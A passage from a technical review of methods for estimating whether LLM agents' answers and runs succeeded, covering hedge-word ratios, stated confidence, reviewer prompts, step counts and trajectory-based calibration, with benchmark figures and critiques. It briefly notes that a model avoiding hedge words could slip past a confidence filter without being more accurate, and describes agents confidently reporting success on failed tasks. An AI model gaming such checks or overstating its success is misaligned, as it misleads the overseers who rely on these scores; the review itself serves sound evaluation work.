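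4. For each phrase $g$, calculate whether its embedding is closer to the checking words or the hedging words:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{check}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}})$$

5. Add the phrase to the checking list if $\Delta(g)$ is far enough above zero and to the hedging list if it is far enough below. Discard it otherwise.

Here $c_{\text{check}}$ and $c_{\text{hedge}}$ are the average embeddings of the ten starting words in each group, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is higher for phrases with more similar meanings.

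If a trace contains $h$ matches from the hedging list and $v$ from the checking list, its hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$R = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero in traces without checking words. A higher ratio means more doubt. The full score combines the ratio with the model's verbalized confidence $V$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{\mu_R - R}{\sigma_R} + \frac{V - \mu_V}{\sigma_V}$$

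The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ describe how the ratio and the stated confidence usually vary for that model. In deployment, they come from the same 90 traces.

The procedure needs almost no correctness labels or manual curation, though Pandey and colleagues describe it as needing none. They set the cutoffs in step 5 separately for each model by inspecting how the phrases were distributed, and they chose ten starting words because that number gave the highest AUROC, which takes labelled answers to calculate. The number of starting words hardly mattered, but when they made all the cutoffs up to 50% tighter or looser, the AUROC of the full score varied by 0.025 and that of the ratio alone by 0.126.

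### One trace by hand

Suppose an airline agent writes this trace: "A second bag is probably $35. Maybe gold members get it free. Let me check the fare rules. They mention one free bag, so perhaps the second costs extra. I'll verify the total: 0 + 35 = 35."

If the hedging list contains "probably", "maybe" and "perhaps", and the checking list contains "check" and "verify", then $h = 3$ and $v = 2$, so the ratio is $3/(2+1) = 1$.

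Suppose also that the agent states a confidence of 80%, and that its 90 sample traces have an average ratio of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and an average stated confidence of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

$$s = \frac{0.6 - 1}{0.4} + \frac{0.8 - 0.9}{0.1} = -1 - 1 = -2$$

This score means that the trace shows more doubt than usual for this agent, both in its wording and in its stated confidence. The score is not a probability. Pandey and colleagues' default rule accepts a hedged answer only if its score is at least 0, so this one would go to a person.

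The ratio depends only on the agent's words, not on what its checks found. If the agent had written "Let me check the fare rules. The page won't load", the word "check" would still have lowered the ratio. Airline traces can also contain "check-in", which the matching counts as checking because it treats a hyphen as the end of a word. Adding "check-in opens at noon" to the trace lowers its ratio from 1 to 0.75.

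The signs in the paper's deployment formula and pseudocode are inconsistent. The formula subtracts the average ratio from the negated ratio, but the pseudocode stores that average as a positive number. Following both literally would make the first part of the example $(-1 - 0.6)/0.4 = -4$ instead of −1. The ranking wouldn't change, but far more answers would fall below 0.

### Does the ratio beat asking for a number?

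Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), 300 varied reasoning problems (BBH) and 300 exam questions with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro). Four models supplied full traces. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied only summaries written by their providers' systems. The table gives the average AUROC over the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

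| Score | All | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio plus verbalized confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length plus verbalized confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Verbalized confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The ratio had a tiny lead over verbalized confidence overall, but which signal did better depended heavily on the model. Verbalized confidence had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 21 combinations, including all 12 that involved Claude, Grok and the two GPT-OSS models. The ratio did better in the other eight, which involved Qwen3 and Gemini. On Gemini's BBH answers, for example, verbalized confidence scored 0.532, close to guessing, while the ratio scored 0.645.

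The benefit of adding the ratio to verbalized confidence is just as uneven. AUROC rose by 0.095 on average for the two Qwen3 models and Gemini, but by only 0.006 for the other four. If a model's stated confidence is already a good signal, a developer has little to gain from the word lists. The ratio could be valuable if the stated confidence is a poor signal, or if the developer has only old logs in which nobody asked for a number.

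Trace length is easier to compute than the ratio, and there is little evidence that the ratio works better when combined with verbalized confidence. The ratio combination beat the length combination in 12 of 21 comparisons, with an average advantage of 0.014 ($p = 0.15$). On full traces it won 9 of 12, with an average advantage of 0.032 ($p = 0.026$), but on summaries it lost 6 of 9. These tests treat the comparisons as independent, although each model appears three times and all of the models answered the same questions, so even the $p$-value of 0.026 may overstate the evidence. The ratio combination also beat a method based on repeated sampling, which needs ten answers per question and reached 0.741.

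The ratio might improve if it accounted for where hedges occur. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the uncertainty in the models' token probabilities fell during both right and wrong traces, but in different ways. Scores based on the shape of that decline had an AUROC of up to 0.807 on math and logic problems. A "maybe" in the last paragraph could therefore be a stronger warning than one in the first, but the ratio counts them equally.

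### Traces without any hedging

*SELFDOUBT* found no match from its hedging list in 1,384 traces, 25.4% of the total, and 96.1% of the answers from those traces were right. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that answers with hedged traces were right about 75% of the time. Unhedged final answers were much less reliable in *Wrong with Confidence*, where 40% were wrong. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and neither compared the same model's traces and final answers using one word list.

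The filter misses about 70% of right answers because their traces contain hedging words. This share depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Traces without hedging | Share of its traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 425 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 406 | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 233 | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 205 | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 77 | 9.7% | 96.1% |
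| Qwen3 4B | 31 | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini's 57.1% is four right answers out of seven, too small a sample to judge the filter. Pandey and colleagues recommend switching the filter off if fewer than four of the 90 sample traces are free of hedging, a rule that excludes only Gemini.

Claude and Grok account for 60% of the unhedged traces but only 29% of all traces. If they are also more accurate than the other models, part of the gap between 96% and 75% comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. Developers can test the signal fairly by comparing one model's hedged and unhedged answers on one type of task.

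Pandey and colleagues also report a figure of 99.4%, based on an audit of the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. One person reviewed them and attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading, 16 to ambiguous questions and only 8 to real mistakes by the model. Some of the corrections are convincing. For example, one model lost a point for choosing "period" when the key gave the equivalent "row number on periodic table".

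But the audit could only raise the figure, because nobody re-examined the 1,330 answers marked right, and a faulty key can also give credit for a wrong answer. The paper claims that the order of the audit's categories would, if anything, inflate the number of real mistakes, but the order lowers it, because a case counted as a mistake only after the reviewer had ruled out both other explanations. Counting all the ambiguous cases as mistakes gives 98.3%. The audit also left out hedged answers, whose accuracy would presumably rise too if someone corrected their labels. The 96.1% is therefore the figure to compare with the others.

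The proposed procedure is to accept every unhedged answer, score the rest with the ratio and verbalized confidence, and accept those scoring 0 or above. Pandey and colleagues accepted 70.7% of answers this way, and 89.7% of those were right. With Gemini excluded, the unhedged answers were right 96.3% of the time, which implies about 86% for the accepted hedged answers. Under the airline's 90% cutoff from earlier, staff should check the accepted hedged answers. About 58% of the rejected answers were also right, so a system that discarded them would lose many correct answers.

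### Full traces and summaries

A provider's summary can remove hedges that were in the original reasoning. Hedging was absent from 35.4% of the summaries and 17.7% of the full traces. Shorter text would be expected to contain fewer hedges, but the models also differ, so this gap doesn't prove that summarizing removed them. A summary may lack hedging because the model was confident or because the summary left the hedges out.

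Gemini is an exception, with at least one hedge in 99% of its summaries. Pandey and colleagues attribute its poor results to summaries that supplied few usable phrases, but that should have produced fewer matches. Gemini also had the loosest cutoff for adding phrases to its hedging list (0.05, compared with 0.20 for Qwen3 4B), so the list may have been too broad.

The model-specific lists matter most for summaries. With only the ten starting words, the ratio's AUROC for Claude fell from 0.834 to 0.700 on MMLU-Pro. A list built for a model on one kind of task may still work on another. When the researchers built the lists from 90 traces on a different dataset, MuSR, the full score's AUROC fell by less than 0.01 for six of the models and by 0.04 for Gemini.

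A developer who relies on summaries also depends on a system that the provider can change. Shorter summaries could make the agent look more confident even if its answers stayed the same, as could a switch to a less wordy model.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such changes in style. Telling a model to avoid words like "maybe" could let many more answers through the no-hedging filter without making any of them more accurate. Some BBH tasks ask for a short free answer, such as a number or a sorted list of words, although they describe their datasets as multiple-choice only. The study includes no essays, programs or other long work.

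### From single questions to agent runs

None of these studies tested hedge counts on agents that use tools over several steps. In its conference abstract, *SELFDOUBT* presents the method as a building block for "future agentic evaluation". A 2026 workshop on uncertainty in agentic systems accepted the paper by Devic and colleagues, but their experiments also used single questions. The closest evidence on length comes from Hathidara's text games, described in the first section, where step number and output length together predicted success better than the trained model's stated confidence.

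The no-hedging filter would probably accept very few long runs. Suppose each step of a run has its own trace, and 53.3% of those traces contain no hedging, the same share as in Claude's answers. If the steps were independent, only about 4% of five-step runs would contain no hedging. Applying the filter only to the last step would accept more runs, but it would miss doubts that the agent raised earlier and never resolved.

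The ratio may also mismeasure how agents check their work. A model answering an exam question can only check its answer in text, so it may write "let me verify". An agent can look up a booking after changing it, which is a much better check than writing about checking. But the lookup appears in the trajectory as a tool call, so the ratio doesn't count it unless the agent also writes a word on the checking list. An agent that wrote "maybe the change didn't save" and then confirmed the new flight with a lookup could get a worse score than one that wrote "let me verify" and looked up nothing.

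## Is it better to ask the agent for a number?

A developer who controls an agent's prompt can ask the agent for the probability that the task succeeded instead of inferring its confidence from hedging words. Agents usually give numbers that are far too high to use as probabilities. How well the numbers rank successful runs above failed ones depends on the task and the model. In some cases the ranking is worse than guessing, and in others it is good enough to choose between several attempts at the same question.

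### How to ask

A developer can ask for a number before, during or after a run. Before a run, the agent has seen only the task, so its answer can reflect little more than how hard the task looks. During a run, the agent can state a number with each tool call, after the reasoning that leads to the call, or in a separate exchange after each step. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of failure prediction in long tasks, tried all three of these during-run methods. After a run, the agent can rate its finished work.

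The answer may come from the session that did the work or from a new one. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent in its own session, so it could look back over everything it had done. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead opened new sessions of the same model and showed them the task and, in some cases, the work.

The airline prompt in the study by Rabanser and colleagues tells the agent that it has just completed a task and lists five things to consider:

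- whether it met errors or failures
- whether it could complete all the necessary steps
- how clear the task was
- how reliable its information and tools were
- whether it is uncertain about anything

It then asks for a number from 0 to 100 and describes each band of about 20 points, starting with "Very uncertain, likely incorrect" at the bottom. The version for research questions also asks whether the agent verified its answer through several sources. The airline version doesn't tell the agent to look at the booking again. If a flight change failed without an error message, the agent would have met no errors and completed every step it planned, so the list would lead it to give a high score.

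P(True) also starts with a question to the model, but the score doesn't come from the text of the reply. The model receives a task, a proposed answer and the question of whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next word, often as a share of the two permitted words:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

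If the model gives 0.72 to "True" and 0.18 to "False", the score is $0.72/0.90 = 0.8$. When an answer can be phrased in several ways, the probability of any one wording falls, but this score doesn't, because it is the probability of a verdict. It can also take any value, whereas stated numbers tend to cluster and leave many runs tied. But it requires token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

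Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022, along with P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question before it responds. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues prompted chat models to state their confidence as a number. According to *DualStake* (2026), this early work showed that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities, which training on human feedback can distort. Those studies concerned single answers, but an agent's number has to cover a whole run.

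### Before and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. New sessions of each model then estimated the chance of success in three ways. One session read the task and the code before any attempt, but couldn't run or change anything. A reviewer saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated how likely it was to be correct. A bug-hunting reviewer saw the same patch, but was prompted to look for flaws before giving a number.

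| Model and success rate | Estimate | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the attempt | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the attempt | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
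| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the attempt | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | Review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Gemini's reviewers predicted 77% success for patches that worked 22% of the time. Before the attempts, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank one task below another. None of the nine sets of estimates beat the Brier score from simply giving every task the model's overall success rate, which would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

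For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. This is weak evidence, because none of the three differences is statistically significant, and GPT's AUROC of 0.62 has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead for all three models a quarter of the time, even if the models' results were independent. They weren't, since all three models worked on the same tasks.

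Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from what makes the task hard. One task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the solution depended on an exact internal name it couldn't look up. The reviewer, shown a tidy patch, called the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

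This doesn't show that an agent should rate its work before starting instead of at the end of its own session. The reviewers saw the patch but not the trajectory, so they had no record of failed commands or abandoned approaches. The related claim, that reviewers are worse calibrated than sessions that haven't seen a patch, has clear support only for GPT. For Claude the two ECEs are almost equal, and for Gemini the reviewers did better.

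### Asking for bugs

The bug-hunting prompt had the lowest ECE for every model, and one case shows how it can help. A patch for a library catalogue added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked right and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that a later function dropped the field before returning the result, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed.

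But when most patches fail, a reviewer can also improve its ECE by lowering every estimate. GPT's reviewers did roughly that under the bug-hunting prompt, which cut their estimates by 0.11 on working patches and 0.12 on broken ones without improving the ranking. Adjusting the ordinary reviews with labelled tasks reduced their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting.

When reviewers were prompted to look for bugs, Gemini's estimates fell by 0.05 on working patches and 0.18 on broken ones, and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16. The larger drops on broken patches suggest that the reviewers found some real faults, though neither model's difference is statistically significant. The prompt raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, and the bug-hunting reviewers still gave 45% of failed patches a score of at least 0.7, compared with 72% for ordinary reviewers.

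### Doubt during the run

Kaddour and colleagues also showed unfinished trajectories to new sessions. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters. The estimate rose back to 61% when Claude reviewed the finished patch.

For Claude and GPT, the falling estimates barely predicted which runs would fail, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53 at the three-quarter point. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than on runs that failed (by 0.38), so stopping its runs after a large drop would have tended to stop runs that would have succeeded. Gemini's estimates became more predictive, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

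The average estimate can thus move from too high to too low without becoming more informative. At the three-quarter stage, Claude's estimates had an ECE of 0.21, its second-lowest at any stage, but almost no ability to rank runs.

### Why the numbers run high

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it compared. It suggests this happens because an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. That may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause, because new sessions in the coding study had committed to nothing and were still far too optimistic when they estimated before any attempt.

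Favoritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high.

In the long tasks of *Last Step Matters*, average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.463 halfway through and 0.342 at the end, each almost exactly the average confidence minus the success rate. ECE equals that difference only if confidence is too high in every bin, so there was practically no confidence level at which a user could have trusted the number.

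Hard tasks make overconfidence look worse. An agent that always answers "75%" looks overconfident on tasks it solves 22% of the time and perfectly calibrated on tasks it solves 75% of the time. The coding tasks were hard for all three models, so we can't tell from their results how overconfident they would be on routine work.

### What changed in newer models

Rabanser and colleagues asked 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to rate their own work on 165 GAIA research questions and the 26 verified airline tasks, with five runs per task. Newer models were better calibrated on both benchmarks, most clearly in the Claude family. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated on GAIA, although its reviews in the coding study were 34 points too high.

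Rabanser and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that training is getting better at reducing overconfidence. They didn't test this, and rising success rates could produce the same result. If an agent reports 80% confidence after every run, its ECE falls from 0.4 to zero when its success rate rises from 40% to 80%.

Discrimination mostly got worse on GAIA but generally improved on the airline tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, discriminated notably well. Discrimination may be easier on the airline tasks because the simulated customer can object when something is wrong, and a web page can't. But there were only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between models could be noise. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, which covers 24 months of model development instead of 18, still reports that calibration improved, while discrimination varies by benchmark and has worsened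 in some cases.

### Can a step counter do as well?

Long runs often fail, so the number of steps taken so far is already a crude confidence score. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to this score. At every step, the agent gave the probability that the whole task would succeed. For comparison, the researchers used a simple regression, fitted on other runs, to convert the step number alone into a probability.

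One test used HotpotQA, where the agent has up to six steps to answer a question using information from several articles. The other used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps.

| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | Brier, stated | Brier, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
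| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On HotpotQA the two signals were too close to separate statistically. On ALFWorld the step number was clearly better on both measures. It had some advantage in the Brier comparison because the regression was trained on labelled runs, while the agent's numbers were not adjusted that way, but this doesn't explain the gap in AUROC.

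The step number predicts the outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence tended to be higher in failing runs. The published gaps imply that its stated confidence averaged about 0.6 over the first ten steps and at least 0.83 over the last ten, when nearly all the runs still going were failures.

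The step number isn't always informative. When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the runs were so short and uniform that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Stated confidence ranked them significantly better, but its probabilities were still worse than the step counter's.

These AUROCs compare numbers from different points in different runs, which suits a monitor that has to decide whether to stop an agent. They are less informative about a number that the agent gives once, at the end. The equivalent baseline for that number is the length of the finished run, which a developer can compute from any log.

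The wording of the question also matters. Lin and colleagues also asked the ALFWorld agents for their confidence in each action. Late in the runs, those numbers were too low, while the numbers for the whole task were much too high, so a developer can't substitute one for the other.

### Web agents that gave useful numbers

The best results for stated confidence come from web research tasks. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) told gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 to end each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. Asking for the number doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since DeepSeek answered 30.5% of the questions correctly, compared with an official score of 30.0%.

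Both models were overconfident. DeepSeek's answers with a confidence of 90 to 94 were right only 53% of the time. The airline's rule from the first section skips the check at 0.9 and above, so staff would have accepted all of these answers unchecked. The confidence scores still ranked the answers well. Almost no answers below 70 were right, and those above 95 were right more than twice as often as average.

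Ou and colleagues used this to decide when an agent should try again. They chose a confidence threshold using a separate set of questions. If the confidence in an answer fell below the threshold, the agent started from scratch, for up to ten attempts. If no attempt reached the threshold, they used the answer with the highest confidence.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b: correct | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: correct | Average attempts |
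|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Retry if confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |

On a Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek reached 59.2% with retrying and 59.9% with a majority vote, but retrying took 3.4 attempts instead of ten.

These gains from retrying show that confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Each new attempt ignored the earlier ones, so choosing among them at random would have left gpt-oss-120b's expected accuracy at 33.8%, but choosing by confidence raised it to 52.1%. The link between confidence and accuracy doesn't show this, because a score that only tracked difficulty could have produced the same link by giving low numbers to hard questions, which the agent more often gets wrong.

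Asking for a number may work unusually well in web research, because an agent that can't find a page matching all the clues has direct evidence that its answer is a guess. The prompt also prohibited the agents from replying that they couldn't find an answer, so a success flag would have been the same on almost every run, and a low number was the main way left to admit they hadn't found one.

The retry method is harder to use with agents that change things. A research agent can repeat a search ten times without harm, but a booking agent that starts over may buy a second ticket.

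### Training an agent to give better numbers

Hathidara trained a small model to state better numbers by rewarding each one according to how the whole run ended. The main part of the reward at each step is

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeded. This is one minus a single term of the Brier score, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true chance of success.

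The first experiment used recorded runs from two text games and a web shop. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85, the values given in the first section. After training, steps in the most confident tenth belonged to successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step, up from between 1.1 and 1.6 times. On the web shop, six versions of the reward gave similar results, including some without the Brier score's guarantee, while a reward with no confidence term left the AUROC at 0.56. Using a reward that compares confidence with outcomes therefore seems to matter more than the choice of formula.

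In a second experiment, the agent trained while playing ALFWorld. With four versions of the reward, its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control that rewarded only the correct format. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because the agents learned to give low numbers. Their average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failing runs are longer. Always reporting 5.7% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara makes the same point and relies on the ranking results instead.

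Training improved the ranking mainly between tasks. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence distinguished the tasks it was likely to fail from the others, but it became no better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Within single tasks, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. On tasks where both versions of the agent had mixed results, the estimated change was slightly negative for all four rewards. In a second game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

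The method also requires access to the model's weights and enough runs with known outcomes. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gain in AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.73, on fewer test tasks. *DualStake* applies related training to agents that write research answers, with separate confidence numbers for the evidence and the answer.

### When does a number beat a keyword count?

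None of these studies compared stated confidence with a count of hedging words on the same agent runs. The closest comparison is in *SELFDOUBT*, where stated confidence ranked exam answers better than a hedge-based ratio for four of seven models. The case for asking agents for a number therefore depends partly on how the two signals work.

Asking the agent for a number gives a confidence estimate for every run, whereas most final messages contain no hedge. The number also refers to the task's success, while a hedge may be about something else. Asking can also reveal evidence that the agent left out of its message, such as a search that found nothing. A stated number should therefore work better than a keyword proxy when the agent has seen signs of trouble but its final message is too short or polished to mention them. The web research results fit this pattern.

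A keyword proxy remains useful for old logs. It may also help when a model gives nearly the same number every time, as Gemini did before the coding tasks. A developer can check for this without outcome labels by plotting the numbers from a few dozen runs. If almost all of them are 95 or higher, they are of little use for ranking the runs.

Stated numbers and hedging words both miss failures that the agent hasn't noticed. If a tool accepts a wrong identifier without returning an error, the agent has no more reason to state a low number than to write "perhaps". For example, Lin and colleagues identified the first step in each ALFWorld run that moved the agent further from its goal. At that step, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence in its action was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.84, but only 10% and 8% of those runs succeeded.

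Combining the two signals doesn't solve this, because a silent failure leaves both unchanged. Asking again helps only if it leads someone to look at new evidence, as when the bug-hunting reviewer found the function that dropped the catalogue field. For a flight change, the prompt could tell the agent to look up the booking before it gives a number. If the lookup still shows the old flight, the agent has a reason to lower its number and a chance to fix the booking before the customer leaves.

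## What can be estimated from the whole run?

The closing message "Your flight is changed" can follow different runs. In one, the agent calls the booking tool, looks up the booking and sees the new flight. In another, the first call times out, the agent retries, the tool replies "request accepted", and the agent sends the message without checking the booking. If the software stored token probabilities, they may show that the model became less certain of its next words after the timeout.

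A score based on the trajectory can use this evidence even if the agent never mentions it. When a failure leaves no error in the record, the missing lookup is still visible.

### Counting turns and tool calls

The simplest whole-run score is the run's length. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ran five models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on the airline, retail and telecom customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and on BFCL-v4, a test of tool use over several turns. On the τ²-bench tasks, they checked how well the number of agent turns and tool calls each predicted failure.

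gpt-4o-mini's successful airline runs averaged 9.7 turns and 4.7 tool calls, compared with 14.0 and 8.3 for its failed runs. Across the 15 combinations of model and domain, the published figures average out to an AUROC of 0.66 for turns and 0.63 for tool calls. On the same runs, P(True) averaged only 0.59.

Run length can also be misleading, because an agent can fail by giving up early as well as by repeating steps without making progress. MiniMax-M3's failed retail runs had fewer tool calls than its successful ones (5.4 against 6.6), so a score that was higher for runs with fewer calls had an AUROC of 0.38.

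### Holistic Trajectory Calibration: learning from token probabilities

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, uses labelled runs to learn which patterns of token probability go with failure.

1. Run the agent on a few hundred tasks and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every point in every step.
2. Label each run a success or a failure. In the published tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the agent's answer with the reference answer, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample.
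3. Reduce each run to 48 numbers, called features. Of these, 19 describe how confidence changes between steps, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe how unstable it is within steps, and 5 describe the run's length and how its tokens are spread over the steps.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum to a probability:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

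Here $x$ is the list of features, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the labelled runs. Scoring a new run takes under a millisecond.

Suppose an airline agent's average token probability is 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.88 over four steps. The last step looks fine, and the average of all four is 0.83. The features also include the largest drop between steps, which is 0.30 here. Whether that drop lowers the score depends on what happened after similar drops in the labelled runs.

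The method has two versions, one that keeps all 48 features and one that discards the less useful ones. The table compares the second version with the average token probability in the last step.

| Dataset | AUROC, last step | AUROC, trained method | ECE, last step | ECE, trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.101 | 0.068 |
| GPQA, graduate science without answer options | 0.614 | 0.706 | 0.424 | 0.102 |
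| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.686 | 0.031 |
| GAIA | 0.607 | 0.686 | 0.382 | 0.142 |

Verbalized confidence had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66 on the first three datasets. The trained method's AUROC was higher than the best untrained baseline's by 0.05 on SimpleQA, 0.06 on GPQA and 0.02 on Humanity's Last Exam.

The drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. The baselines' errors imply that the agent answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Scoring every run 0.1 would have given a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as the trained method's. Some baselines also had their scores adjusted using labelled runs, but with temperature scaling, which can lower a score only as far as 0.5, so their scores were bound to stay far too high on a test where the agent succeeded about 10% of the time.

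The method needs new labels when the tasks change. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a version trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644). But its calibration error (ECE) was 0.504 instead of 0.031, because its confidence levels reflected the success rate on MMLU-Pro, which is much easier.

Training on seven datasets gave better calibration on GAIA than training on GAIA itself, with an ECE of 0.118, but the AUROC fell to 0.647. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* presents this general version as a possible "universal reliability layer" for agents. However, its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that would result from giving every run a score of 0.5.

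Length explains part of the method's success too. On runs pooled from the seven datasets, the five length features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling probably raised both figures, because features that indicate which dataset a run came from also indicate how hard it was. On single datasets, the AUROC never exceeded 0.82.

In most of these tasks, the agent answered questions using web searches and Python code. Mammen and colleagues tested the same method on command-line tasks, which are more like the work of agents that change things instead of only answering questions.

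### Token probabilities without labels

A developer without labelled runs has to choose how to combine the probabilities from different steps. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the obvious choices. One of their step scores is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_j$ of the $L$ tokens in an action, which stops long actions from scoring low just because they are long:

$$s = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}$$

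They then took the first step's score, the last, the lowest or the average as the score for the run.

No rule for scoring a whole run from its steps worked reliably. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom requests, one step score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run and 0.23 when taken from the first step alone. The best single rule had an average AUROC of 0.53 across the customer-service combinations. Picking the best rule for each combination after seeing the results would have raised the average to 0.62, but a developer can't do that without labels.

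Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted SAUP, an earlier method that gives some steps more weight when combining their uncertainty. The adapted versions averaged about 0.43, below chance. The researchers' data lacked some of what the original method uses, so they don't treat this as a test of SAUP itself.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs: scoring claims about the run

Many agents run on models that expose neither token probabilities nor their full reasoning. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the visible text of one finished run and needs no labels. The method draws on assurance cases, which safety engineers use to break a claim such as "this system is safe" into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

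1. Start with the claim that the agent completed its task. A language model splits it into smaller claims that must all be true, or restates a general claim in terms of the specific task.
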